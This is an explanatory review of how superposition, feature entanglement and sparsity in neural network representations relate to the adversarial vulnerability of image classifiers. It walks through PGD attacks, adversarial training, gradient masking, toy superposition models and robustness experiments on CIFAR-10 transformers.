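# Entanglement and sparsity in neural network representations, and what they have to do with adversarial robustness

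## What do robustness, entanglement and sparsity mean here?

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone has slightly altered its inputs to mislead it. Neural networks with only ordinary training have almost none. An image classifier that labels about 95% of photographs correctly can get all of them wrong after changes that a person would hardly notice. Szegedy and colleagues described the effect in deep networks in 2013. Researchers have since explained it by the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, by the shape of the boundaries between classes, and by patterns in the training data that predict the label but are easily disrupted. Another explanation is based on how the network arranges its internal activity. Two properties of that arrangement, entanglement and sparsity, may predict how accurate a network is and how easy it is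 to fool. But both words have several meanings, and a result about one meaning often doesn't apply to another.

### Representations and features

A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer consists of units, or neurons, and each unit outputs one number. For a given input, these numbers form a vector, *h*, which is the layer's representation of that input. A layer of 512 units represents each image as a point in a 512-dimensional space, and the arrangement of these points is the network's representational geometry.

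A feature is a property of the input that the network encodes: the colour red, a left-facing curve, a dog's snout. The usual model gives each feature a direction in the space of activations and treats the representation as a weighted sum of those directions:

$$h = \sum_i a_i f_i$$

Here $f_i$ is the direction of feature *i*, and $a_i$ is the strength with which the feature is present. Most features are absent from most inputs, so most of the $a_i$ are zero. The simplest way to read a feature back is to project *h* onto its direction. If all directions have length one, the projection gives

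$$f_i \cdot h = a_i + \sum_{j \neq i} a_j \,(f_i \cdot f_j)$$

The first term is the value we want. The rest is interference, the false signal that other active features add when their directions overlap with $f_i$. When two directions are at right angles, their product $f_i \cdot f_j$ is zero, so the features don't interfere with each other.

This is a somewhat loose model of trained networks. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three definitions of a feature and tentatively favours "a property for which a sufficiently large network would reliably set aside a neuron". Nobody has the list of features for a real network, so researchers estimate it. They often use a sparse autoencoder, a second model that learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation vector from a few of them. These estimates need care, because an autoencoder can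 score well without learning much. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values and which still scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

### Attacks and their budgets

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has changed slightly so that the network gets it wrong, although the correct answer is still the same. The size of the change is measured with a norm and limited by a perturbation budget, ε. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any one pixel value, so an L-infinity budget lets an attacker change every pixel by up to ε. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, so an L2 budget lets an attacker make small changes to many pixels or larger changes to a few.

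The difference matters when comparing results. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual budgets are 8/255 in L-infinity and 0.5 in L2, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. Each budget includes changes that the other excludes. An image has 3,072 values, and moving all of them by 8/255 makes a change of L2 length 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget. Shifting a single value by 0.5 stays within the L2 budget but exceeds the L-infinity budget.

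Benchmarks assume that no change within the budget alters the correct answer. This assumption seems safe for photographs at these budgets, and in an artificial task it can be checked. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) computed labels from a formula, so they could recompute the true class after every attack.

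To find an adversarial example, an attacker who knows the network's weights uses the loss, the quantity that training pushes down and that is large when the network gives the true label *y* a low probability. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input shows which way to move each pixel to raise it. The fast gradient sign method takes one step of size ε in that direction. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps:

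$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi\left(x^{(t)} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{(t)}, y)\right)\right)$$

The attack starts at a random point within the budget. In the L-infinity version, each step computes the gradient at the current image, moves every pixel value by α in the direction that raises the loss, and then applies the projection Π, which moves any value outside the budget back to its edge. The L2 version uses the gradient scaled to length one instead of the gradient's sign, and Π shortens any change longer than ε to length ε. Stevinson and colleagues, for instance, used 50 steps of size ε/4 and five random restarts.

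### Training against attacks

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned PGD into a training method. They wrote the aim of robust training as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \right]$$

The set *S* contains all changes δ within the budget. The attacker solves the inner maximization by finding the worst allowed change to each image, and the defender solves the outer minimization by choosing weights θ for which even the worst change does little harm. Adversarial training alternates between these two problems. For each batch of images, it runs PGD against the current network, computes the loss on the attacked images, and adjusts the weights to lower that loss. The next batch needs new attacks because the weights have changed.

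If the true inner maximum is small for an image, no attack within the budget can succeed on it, but PGD only searches for that maximum and can miss it. To support relying on PGD, Mądry and colleagues started it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that a network that withstands PGD will withstand any attack that uses only gradients, but granted that isolated points with much higher loss might exist.

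Robustness is usually measured by robust accuracy, the share of test inputs a network still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Clean accuracy is the same share without an attack. Mądry and colleagues reported 46% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that applies one standard set of attacks to every entry, later reported 44.04% for their network and 0.00% for an ordinarily trained network with 94.78% clean accuracy.

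*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes in a review of defences that adversarial training scales poorly with model size, lowers accuracy on clean inputs, and gives protection that does not transfer between kinds of perturbation. Researchers still judge every other proposed defence against it, mainly because so few of the others have lasted.

### Why a weak attack proves little

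A robust accuracy figure is only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, because an image counts as robust whenever the attack fails on it, even if an adversarial example exists within the budget. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that one working attack refutes a defence, whereas establishing the defence requires showing that no attack can work.

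The most common cause of inflated robustness figures is gradient masking, where a defence makes the gradients useless to the attacker without removing the adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the ICLR 2018 conference and found that seven seemed strong because of gradient masking. Some contained steps without a usable derivative. Others added randomness, so that a single gradient was mostly noise, or ran such long chains of computation that the gradient vanished or exploded. An attacker can get around these problems by, respectively, substituting a smooth approximation when computing the gradient, averaging the gradient over many random draws, and rewriting the problem in other variables. With these techniques, they broke six of the seven defences completely and the seventh in part.

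Masking often leaves signs, such as one-step attacks beating iterative ones or random guessing finding adversarial examples that PGD missed. The clearest sign is accuracy that stays above zero when the attacker has an unlimited budget, since the attacker can then replace the whole image. In one test in *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of attacks on machine-learning systems in voting, a small network kept 16% accuracy at a budget of 255/255. The attack had failed, so its results at smaller budgets would not have shown how robust the network was.

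The remedy is an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the particular defence being tested. Tests described as adaptive can still miss weaknesses. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen published defences they examined, although the creators of nearly all of them had run adaptive tests. Existing techniques were enough, but no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, and the researchers concluded that designing adaptive attacks can't be automated.

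A more recent case shows how much the measured robustness of a single network can depend on the attack. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) tested a classifier that looks at noisy copies of an image in several resolutions, draws predictions from several internal layers, and combines them by an unusual voting rule. Under AutoAttack, the standard set of attacks that RobustBench uses, it kept 61.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Plain PGD with 500 steps reduced that to 54.0%. Building the attack on a copy that used simple averaging instead of the voting rule, then transferring it to the real defence, reduced accuracy to 32.6%. Averaging gradients over the randomness gave 27.5%, and more steps, more averaging and a different loss gave 11.3%. The sample was only 100 images, but the run-to-run variation of about two points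 is small compared with the total drop of about 50.

Even if robust networks share a property, having it doesn't prove that a network is robust. Attacks on this defence produced patterns that looked like the target class, as they do on many truly robust networks, and this had seemed to be evidence from its internals that the defence worked. The same caution applies to any geometric property. Attackers can also make mistakes, and a bug in an earlier version of this evaluation let the perturbations grow to ten times the permitted size.

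### Where robust accuracy stands

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 adversarially trained models on four RobustBench rankings with ordinary models, and the table gives the most robust entry in each ranking. The best accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is now 75.28%, up from 44% in 2017, but on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the best network still fails on more than half of the attacked images. Robust networks are also less accurate than ordinary ones on clean images. Part of that gap comes from weaker architectures, but even against ordinary networks of the same or similar architecture, the mean loss of clean accuracy ranges from 3.5 points (CIFAR-10, L2) to 17.5 points (CIFAR-100). The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so later results published elsewhere may be higher. The top models in all four rankings use *MeanSparse* (Amini and colleagues,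 2024), which makes the features of an already trained network sparser. The leaderboard figures come from AutoAttack. In the *MeanSparse* paper, an adaptive attack on a smaller network did more damage than ordinary PGD, but a significant part of the robustness gain remained.

| Benchmark and budget | Robust accuracy of the leader | Its clean accuracy | Best ordinary model, clean |
|---|---|---|---|
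| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.00% |

### What "entanglement" can mean

In one sense, features are entangled when they share directions. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles, so a layer that encodes more features than it has dimensions must let some of them overlap. This is called superposition if a suitable decoder can still approximately recover the features. Superposition is probably common. Stevinson and colleagues give the example of ResNet-18, a standard image network that computes scores for 1,000 ImageNet classes from a 512-dimensional representation. Elhage and colleagues gave the first evidence that superposition might help an attacker, using a toy model, a small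 network trained to store more features than it has dimensions.

Entanglement has a second sense, class entanglement, which is the degree to which the representations of different classes are mixed together instead of forming separate clusters. Researchers measure it from distances between data points, for instance with the soft nearest neighbour loss, without needing a list of features.

Either of these can occur without the other. Suppose a two-dimensional layer puts ten classes in ten tight clusters, evenly spaced around a circle. The classes do not mix, but the directions of neighbouring classes have an inner product of 0.81, which is heavy overlap. Now suppose the layer instead encodes two features, colour and size, at right angles. One class contains large red and small blue objects, and the other contains small red and large blue ones. The features do not overlap, but the classes are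 entangled, because the four combinations form a square with each class on opposite corners, so each corner's nearest neighbours belong to the other class.

The third sense comes from research on disentanglement, which aims for representations where each unit tracks one factor of variation, such as lighting or pose. In this sense, a unit is entangled when it mixes several factors. A unit that responds to several unrelated features is called polysemantic. Polysemantic units do not prove superposition, as Shi and colleagues show with a small example.

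Take two units and two features, with $f_1 = (1, 0)$ and $f_2 = (0, 1)$. The first unit outputs $a_1$ and the second $a_2$, one feature each. Now turn both directions by 45 degrees, so that $f_1 = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $f_2 = (-1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The representation becomes

$$h = \left( \frac{a_1 - a_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \; \frac{a_1 + a_2}{\sqrt{2}} \right)$$

Both units now respond to both features. But $f_1 \cdot f_2$ is still zero, and projecting *h* onto $f_1$ returns exactly $a_1$. There is no interference or superposition, and rotating the axes back restores the original arrangement.

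Rotating a representation can mix its units without changing the network's robustness. If the next step is a linear map, the reverse rotation can be built into that map. The network then computes the same function as before, so it has the same adversarial examples and the same robust accuracy. If each unit first passes through its own nonlinear function, the linear map generally can't undo the rotation. Even so, the number of polysemantic units is weak evidence about superposition and weaker evidence about vulnerability to attacks. A finding that robust networks have less mixed units, or better separated classes, would not show that their features overlap less.

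### What "sparsity" can mean

Activation sparsity means that only a small share of a layer's units is active on any one input. K-winners-take-all, one of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke, imposes it directly by keeping the largest activations in each layer and setting the rest to zero, which masked gradients. Weight sparsity means that most of the network's connections are zero, usually because of pruning during or after training. *Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026), for example, reports that a network with 80% of its weights removed withstood PGD better than the full one. That result is not evidence about sparse activations, because a heavily pruned network can still have every unit active on every image. Activations can also be sparse in a network with no zero weights.

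The remaining kind of sparsity is a property of the data. Inputs are sparse when each contains few of the features that the network could encode, as a photograph contains few of the world's objects. Sparse inputs do not guarantee sparse activations, since one active feature in the rotated example switches on both units.

Sparsity also creates a possible weakness, because superposition relies on inputs being sparse. Shi and colleagues give the example of three features in a plane whose directions are 120 degrees apart, so each pair has an inner product of −1/2. If a single feature is active with strength 1, projection returns 1 for that feature and −1/2 for the other two, and a decoder that sets negative values to zero recovers all three exactly. If all three are active with equal strength, their directions cancel, *h* is zero, and no decoder can distinguish the input from one with no active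 features. Natural data may almost never contain the second case, but Stevinson and colleagues point out that an attacker can construct inputs that activate features in combinations natural data never produces.

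## Does storing more features than dimensions make a network easier to attack?

Storing more features than dimensions, known as superposition, makes small artificial networks easier to attack. Researchers can control how many features such a network packs into each dimension, and the more it packs, the more damage a small change to the input can do. It is much less certain that this explains why ordinary image classifiers are so easy to fool, because nobody yet knows how to control superposition throughout a large trained network.

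### The toy model

Elhage and colleagues wanted a network whose features they knew in advance, so they used the features themselves as the input. Each input *x* is a list of *n* numbers, one per feature. A feature is absent, with value zero, with probability *S*, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the *n* numbers into a hidden layer of *m* units, where *m* is smaller than *n*, and then tries to rebuild them:

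$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

The ReLU function sets negative values to zero and leaves positive values unchanged. Column *i* of *W*, written $W_i$, is the direction of feature *i*, so multiplying *h* by $W^\top$ projects it onto every feature direction. The bias *b* is a learned constant added to each output. Training reduces the squared difference between *x* and *x'*, with more weight on the more important features.

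What the network learns depends on how sparse the inputs are. With five features and two hidden units, a network trained on dense inputs stores the two most important features at right angles and drops the other three. At 80% sparsity it stores four features, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it stores all five, in a pentagon.

The reason is easiest to see for inputs with only one active feature. If all features are equally important and the active one has strength 1, the loss is

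$$\sum_i \left(1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(\|W_i\|^2 + b_i)\right)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} \mathrm{ReLU}(W_j \cdot W_i + b_j)^2$$

The first sum shrinks as the network stores more features. The second is the error from interference, where feature *i* leaks into the output for feature *j*. The ReLU removes the leak when the overlap is negative, and a slightly negative bias removes it when the overlap is positive but small. Extra features therefore add little interference as long as few of them occur together. Without the ReLU, every overlap adds error, and storing more features than there are dimensions never lowers the total loss.

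To measure superposition, Elhage and colleagues use the number of features per dimension:

$$\frac{\|W\|_F^2}{m}$$

The squared Frobenius norm $\|W\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared lengths of the columns of $W$. Columns have length about one for stored features and about zero for dropped ones, so the sum roughly counts the stored features. Dividing it by the number of hidden units gives the number of features per dimension, and a value above one means superposition. In networks with 400 features and 30 hidden units, this value tended to plateau at 1 and at 2 as the inputs became sparser. At 2, the features form opposite pairs, and each pair shares one dimension.

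### How interference helps an attacker

Row *i* of the matrix $W^\top W$ shows how much each input feature contributes to output *i* before the bias and the ReLU. Without superposition, the row for the first feature is (1, 0, 0, 0, …), so an attacker can change the first output only by changing the first feature. With superposition, the row is more like (1, *c*, −*c*, *c*, …), where *c* is a small number. The attacker can then also change every other feature slightly, choosing the direction of each change so that they all push the first output the same way. On natural inputs, few of these contributions occur together, so the bias can offset them. But the attacker's contributions all have the same sign, and their sum can exceed the bias.

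If we ignore the ReLU and the bias, an attacker who can change the input by at most λ in L2 length can change output *i* by at most λ times the length of row *i*. In a pentagon, the row is (1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31). Its squared length is 2.5, which is also the number of features per dimension (five features in two dimensions). In general, if *n* directions of length one are spread evenly over *m* dimensions, every row has squared length *n*/*m*. The squared error that an attacker can cause in one output should therefore grow in proportion to the number of features per dimension.

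Elhage and colleagues measured something close to this by comparing each network with one that had no superposition, allowing input changes of up to a tenth of the average input length. Vulnerability rose more than threefold as superposition formed, and its curve closely followed the number of features per dimension. Gradient search had worked badly because the ReLUs were off 99% of the time on very sparse inputs and passed no gradient, which is a form of unintended gradient masking. They therefore computed the best attack on each output directly from the rows of $W^\top W$ and used the one that did the most harm. The calculation above describes exactly this attack, so the close match is probably due in part to the choice of attack.

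More training data would not remove this weakness, because superposition is the best solution for sparse inputs even with unlimited data. Elhage and colleagues were hesitant to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice, since there are good explanations that don't involve it. They noted that if superposition were a major cause, robust networks would be less accurate, because they would have to store fewer features, and might be easier to interpret. The same attack might also work on different networks if correlations in the data lead those networks to arrange their features in the same way.

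### Varying the amount of superposition

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, repeated the experiment with 100 equally important features and 20 hidden units. They trained 30 networks at different levels of sparsity, ranging from every feature being present in every input to each feature being present a tenth of the time. Using Elhage and colleagues' method of constructing attacks, they found a correlation of about 0.99 between features per dimension and vulnerability.

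That attack targets a single output, however, while the loss adds up the errors in all of them. For their main results, Gorton and Lewis used a different attack, which adds a little noise so that gradients can get through and then takes one gradient step. Vulnerability again rose with superposition overall, but it dropped sharply when the features formed opposite pairs. Gorton and Lewis did not expect the drop and do not explain it. It possibly happens because a feature in such a pair overlaps with only one other feature, which leaves the attacker few others to exploit, but nobody seems to have tested this. A network's vulnerability therefore depends on how its features are arranged as well as on the number of features per dimension.

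The experiment also has a confound. Changing the sparsity changes the test inputs as well as the superposition, so the 30 networks were not tested on the same task. Gorton and Lewis argue that sparser inputs should work against their result, because they leave more ReLUs off and so block more small changes. Adversarial training gives a partial check, since it lowers superposition in this toy model without changing the data. Gorton and Lewis found this, as did Elimadi (2026) in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*. The adversarially trained networks showed the same trend, though many were more robust than their level of superposition would suggest.

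In the toy model, the inputs are the features, so an attacker can adjust each feature separately. Someone attacking an image classifier can only change pixels and has to find a pattern that shifts many features at once. Gorton and Lewis suggest that depth makes up for this disadvantage, because an attack can create small false activations in one layer that act as the altered inputs for an attack on the next.

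They looked for signs of this in ResNet-18, using sparse autoencoders to count the active features. In the last stage of the network, clean images activated 126 features on average, and images attacked with PGD activated 351. The one-step attack raised the count only to 128. An attack that works through interference should activate many extra features, so the PGD result is consistent with one. But any attack that pushes a layer into an unusual state might do the same, and the count does not show whether the extra features caused the error or just accompanied it.

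Gorton and Lewis think superposition might be the primary cause of adversarial examples. They argue mostly that it could explain six facts about these examples, including the noise-like appearance of the perturbations and the high cost of adversarial training. These facts were all known beforehand, and other explanations cover several of them, so the argument is little more than a reason to test the idea.

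### The best attack on a compressed classifier

The networks so far only rebuild their inputs, so an attack can increase their error but cannot make them give a wrong answer. Stevinson and colleagues built a similar toy model that classifies. Each input number is a piece of evidence for one class, and the true label is the class with the most evidence in total. The network compresses the input and computes a score, or logit, for each class:

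$$h = W_e x, \qquad z = W_d h$$

The network answers with the class that has the highest logit. Column *i* of $W_e$, written $v_i$, is the direction in which input *i* moves the representation. Row *c* of $W_d$, written $w_c$, is the direction in which moving the representation raises the logit of class *c*. In the trained networks, $v_i$ and $w_c$ nearly coincide when input *i* is evidence for class *c*.

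Suppose an attacker wants to turn an input of class *j* into one that the network assigns to class *k*. The attacker needs to raise the margin

$$z_k - z_j = (w_k - w_j)^\top h$$

A change δ to the input moves *h* by $W_e\delta$, so it changes the margin by

$$(w_k - w_j)^\top W_e\, \delta = g^\top \delta, \qquad \text{where } g = W_e^\top (w_k - w_j)$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $g^\top\delta$ is at most the length of *g* times the length of δ, and it reaches that value only when the two point the same way. With an L2 budget of ε, the best attack is therefore

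$$\delta^* = \varepsilon\, \frac{W_e^\top (w_k - w_j)}{\|W_e^\top (w_k - w_j)\|}$$

and it raises the margin by ε‖*g*‖. Entry *i* of the attack is proportional to $v_i \cdot (w_k - w_j)$. The attacker raises the inputs whose directions point from *j* towards *k* and lowers those whose directions point the other way.

This formula holds for any network of this linear form, with or without superposition, so, as Shi and colleagues point out in their survey, the formula alone does not establish that superposition is the source of the vulnerability. Superposition changes which entries of *g* are nonzero. If all the directions are at right angles, only the entries for *j* and *k* are nonzero, and these are the two amounts of evidence that the choice between *j* and *k* should depend on. If the directions overlap, the attacker can also use evidence for classes that have nothing to do with that choice.

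An example with four classes makes the difference visible. Put their directions in a plane at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and let the network read each class along the same direction:

$$w_1 = (1, 0), \quad w_2 = (0, 1), \quad w_3 = (-1, 0), \quad w_4 = (0, -1)$$

The input (0.6, 0.4, 0, 0.1) lists the evidence for each class, and class 1 has the most. The representation is *h* = (0.6, 0.3), the logits for classes 1 and 2 are 0.6 and 0.3, and the network correctly answers class 1.

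To push the input towards class 2, the attacker computes $w_2 - w_1 = (-1, 1)$ and takes its dot product with each class direction, which gives *g* = (−1, 1, 1, −1). Adding 0.08*g* changes the input to (0.52, 0.48, 0.08, 0.02). Class 1 still has the most evidence, so it is still the correct answer. But the representation is now (0.44, 0.46). These are also the first two logits, so the network answers class 2.

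Half of the shift in the margin came from the inputs for classes 3 and 4. The directions for classes 1 and 3 are opposite, so raising the evidence for class 3 lowered the logit for class 1. The directions for classes 2 and 4 are also opposite, so lowering the evidence for class 4 raised the logit for class 2. If the four directions were orthogonal, the logits would equal the evidence and the network would still predict class 1.

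An attacker with the same budget could make the orthogonal network switch to class 2 by changing only the first two inputs, to about 0.487 and 0.513. But the altered input would then contain the most evidence for class 2, so the network would be right and the input would not be an adversarial example.

### Tests in the toy classifier

Stevinson and colleagues first checked whether PGD finds the attack that the formula predicts. The cosine similarity between the two attacks was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random directions had a similarity of 0.00. Adding a ReLU and a bias to the output made no difference in the two larger settings.

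This result is less impressive than it looks, because PGD follows the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. In a linear network with the usual classification loss, that gradient is a weighted sum of terms $W_e^\top w_c$. When only two classes are in contention, the sum reduces to a multiple of $W_e^\top(w_k - w_j)$, which is the predicted attack, so PGD was almost certain to match it. Attacks without access to the gradient are a better test. In the largest setting, an attack that estimates the gradient from small trial changes had a similarity of 0.79 with the prediction, and one that relies on random search had 0.55. Both values are lower than PGD's but still far above chance.

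Other experiments bear more directly on superposition. When Stevinson and colleagues gave the network as many dimensions as classes, it learned orthogonal directions, and 1,000 attempted attacks produced no adversarial examples at any budget they tried. In another experiment, they forced one class direction to stay orthogonal to the rest while the others overlapped. Attacks between the overlapping classes then did not change the inputs of the orthogonal class, as the formula predicts.

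The complete absence of successful attacks is hard to interpret. A wide enough network can compute the labelling rule exactly, and a network that is always right has no adversarial examples, whatever caused them in narrower networks. Shi and colleagues add that the experiment changes the layer's width relative to the number of classes. It does not show what would happen if a network with too few dimensions could keep its features apart.

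Intermediate amounts of compression are more informative. Stevinson and colleagues varied the number of classes in networks with two and five hidden dimensions and measured robust accuracy at a budget of 0.2.

| Classes per dimension | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy, two dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Robust accuracy, five dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

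Robust accuracy falls in both rows as more classes share each dimension. This crowding seems to lower robustness apart from any effect of the number of classes, which could also lower it by adding competing classes and narrowing the correct class's lead. The network with ten classes in five dimensions kept 87.2% robust accuracy, while the one with eight classes in two dimensions kept 11.1%.

Stevinson and colleagues also conclude that extra dimensions help when the crowding is the same, but this held at only three of the four levels of crowding. With one class per dimension, the wider network did worse. Robust accuracy there was also only 92.0%, which is odd if no attack can succeed. This is probably because robust accuracy also counts mistakes on clean inputs, and perhaps attacks that changed the true class, neither of which is an adversarial example in the strict sense.

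The effect of an attack depends on how the class directions are arranged, as well as on the number of classes per dimension. Suppose three classes share a plane, with the first two at right angles. If the third direction lies exactly between them, an attack from class 1 to class 2 doesn't change the third input, because its products with $w_1$ and $w_2$ cancel. If the third direction is turned by 90 degrees, the same attack changes the third input more than either of the others, even though both networks have three classes in two dimensions. The drop that Gorton and Lewis observed for opposite pairs also shows that arrangement matters.

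### Why one attack can fool several networks

Attackers often don't have access to the network they want to fool. They can train their own network, attack it, and then try the same attack on the target. This often works, and researchers call it transfer. If attacks depend on how a network arranges its features, they should transfer between networks that arrange their features the same way.

In the linear toy model, two networks compute the same function if one's feature directions are a rotated copy of the other's. They therefore have the same best attack, even if their weights look completely different.

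Elhage and colleagues found that correlations in the data influence how a network arranges its features, which helps explain why two separately trained networks would end up with the same arrangement. Interference between two features does the most harm when both are active, so Elhage's toy networks tended to put features that occur together at right angles. Features that never occur together tended to point in opposite directions, where the ReLU could remove the interference. Stronger correlations leave fewer good arrangements.

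Stevinson and colleagues tested how training data affects both the overlap patterns in networks and the transfer of attacks between them. They used three kinds of data: independent inputs, inputs in pairs that were active together, and classes arranged in a circle, where neighbours tended to be active at the same time. They trained ten networks on each kind and compared all 45 pairs of networks. For six classes in two dimensions, the correlation between two networks' overlap patterns averaged 0.18 with independent inputs, 0.47 with paired inputs and 0.92 with the circle. The share of attacks that transferred was 5%, 33% and 98%, respectively.

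The effect is large. The failures occur because an attack consists of many small nudges that add up in one arrangement of features but partly cancel in another.

The evidence from image classifiers is more indirect. When Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 from different random starting points, the overlaps between class directions were similar across runs, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.99. Similar classes, such as cats and dogs, ended up close together. These shared arrangements could explain why attacks transfer between image classifiers, but Stevinson and colleagues tested transfer only on the toy networks. Attacks might instead transfer because networks trained on the same images learn to rely on the same fragile patterns.

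One of their additional results suggests a way to tell the two apart. When they started from a transformer already trained on millions of other images, accuracy on CIFAR-10 came close to 100%, and the arrangement of the classes varied randomly from one run to the next. If attacks transfer because networks share an arrangement, they should transfer less well between these networks. The comparison would need care, because these networks share layers from the earlier training.

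### Attacks on image classifiers

Nobody has a list of the features in real images, but the class directions are known. They are the rows of the weight matrix in the network's last layer, the classification head. Stevinson and colleagues added a narrow layer just before this head in a 12-layer vision transformer. For the ten classes of CIFAR-10, they tested layer widths of 2, 3, 5 and 10.

For each successful attack, they compared two lists with one number per class. The first list shows how strongly the change to the image pushes each class's logit, according to the gradients. The second shows the push predicted from the overlaps in the head, $w_c \cdot (w_t - w_s)$ for each class *c*, where *s* is the true class and *t* is the class the network chose under attack. They excluded *s* and *t* because the lists would agree on those classes in any successful attack. For instance, an attack that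 made the network classify a truck as a car also pushed the ship logit up and the horse logit down, as predicted from the overlaps.

The correlation between the two lists fell from 0.89 at a width of 2 to 0.16 at a width of 10. It also fell in other architectures, from 0.80 to 0.33 in ResNet-50 and from 0.70 to 0.15 in MLP-Mixer, an image network without convolutions or attention. On CIFAR-100, the correlation for the transformer fell from 0.61 to 0.34.

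Part of this pattern follows from how a classification head works. The logit for class *c* is $w_c \cdot h$, so a small change to the image that moves *h* by Δ*h* changes that logit by about $w_c \cdot \Delta h$. The first list is therefore roughly the dot products of the class directions with Δ*h*, and the second is their dot products with $w_t - w_s$. The two lists agree whenever the attack moves the representation roughly from the true class towards the other one, which a successful attack more or less has to do. In two dimensions, there are few other ways to move. In ten dimensions, with class directions nearly at right angles, the second list is close to zero for all the bystander classes, so it has little variation to correlate with the first.

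A high correlation thus shows what shape the attacks take in a compressed network, but not that compression made them easier to find. A network could be equally vulnerable with and without overlapping class directions and still produce the same correlations.

Another experiment dropped the narrow layer and instead varied weight decay, a training penalty that keeps weights small. Strong weight decay makes a network use fewer of its available dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues estimated how many were in use by counting the principal components needed to explain 95% of the variance. As they increased the penalty, this number fell from 29 to 6 in a layer of 384 units, and the correlation between the two lists rose from 0.14 to 0.79. The largest increase, from 0.40 to 0.68, came when the number of dimensions dropped from 10 to 9, just below the number of classes.

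So overlap can arise in a wide layer without anyone imposing it. Stevinson and colleagues infer that standard regularization may accidentally create vulnerabilities. This goes beyond their evidence, because they report how the correlation changed with weight decay but not how robust accuracy changed.

### How much of the vulnerability comes from superposition?

Stevinson and colleagues measured accuracy under attack for the transformers with a narrow layer, using an L-infinity budget of 2/255, a quarter of the usual budget for CIFAR-10. They also tested the networks on images with ordinary corruptions such as blur and noise.

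| Width of the narrow layer | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean overlap of class directions | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Correlation between attack and head | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| Clean accuracy | 57.6% | 78.2% | 87.5% | 89.1% |
| Accuracy on corrupted images | 50.2% | 66.5% | 74.8% | 77.2% |
| Accuracy under attack | 11.5% | 12.9% | 13.4% | 13.8% |

This test was meant to rule out a simple alternative explanation, that compressed networks are just worse at everything. Accuracy on corrupted images rises and falls with clean accuracy, while accuracy under attack stays low throughout, so adversarial vulnerability does not seem to reflect a general lack of capacity.

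But the same results fit poorly with the idea that superposition in the head makes these networks vulnerable. Between the narrowest and the widest layer, the mean overlap fell by a factor of five, but accuracy under attack rose by only 2.3 points. The attack also removed a slightly larger share of the widest network's correct answers, about 85%, compared with 80% for the narrowest. So overlap between class directions is not the main reason the widest network is easy to fool.

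Superposition could still play a larger role, for two reasons. First, the ten class directions are only a tiny part of what a transformer represents, and its earlier layers probably hold many more features than dimensions at every width in the table. Widening the last layer would leave all of that overlap in place. Second, the attack may have been too strong to reveal differences between the four networks, since it broke most predictions in all of them. A smaller budget might reveal those differences. There isn't much evidence yet for or against either possibility.

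Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, not that it is necessary. The toy experiments support that claim well. An attack exploits whichever weakness needs the smallest change to the input, and they suggest that superposition may be the main weakness where capacity is limited and a secondary one elsewhere. The table above is what one would expect if attacks usually exploit some other weakness, or superposition somewhere else in the network.

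In their survey, Shi and colleagues similarly accept that controlled examples link shared directions to vulnerability, but they consider it unresolved whether deep networks in general need superposition to be vulnerable and how common the mechanism is in them. They also note that the evidence from full-sized networks relies on indirect measures. Stevinson and colleagues define features by the classification head, and Gorton and Lewis infer superposition from how well a sparse autoencoder can reconstruct a layer's activations, which might also depend on other properties of the network.

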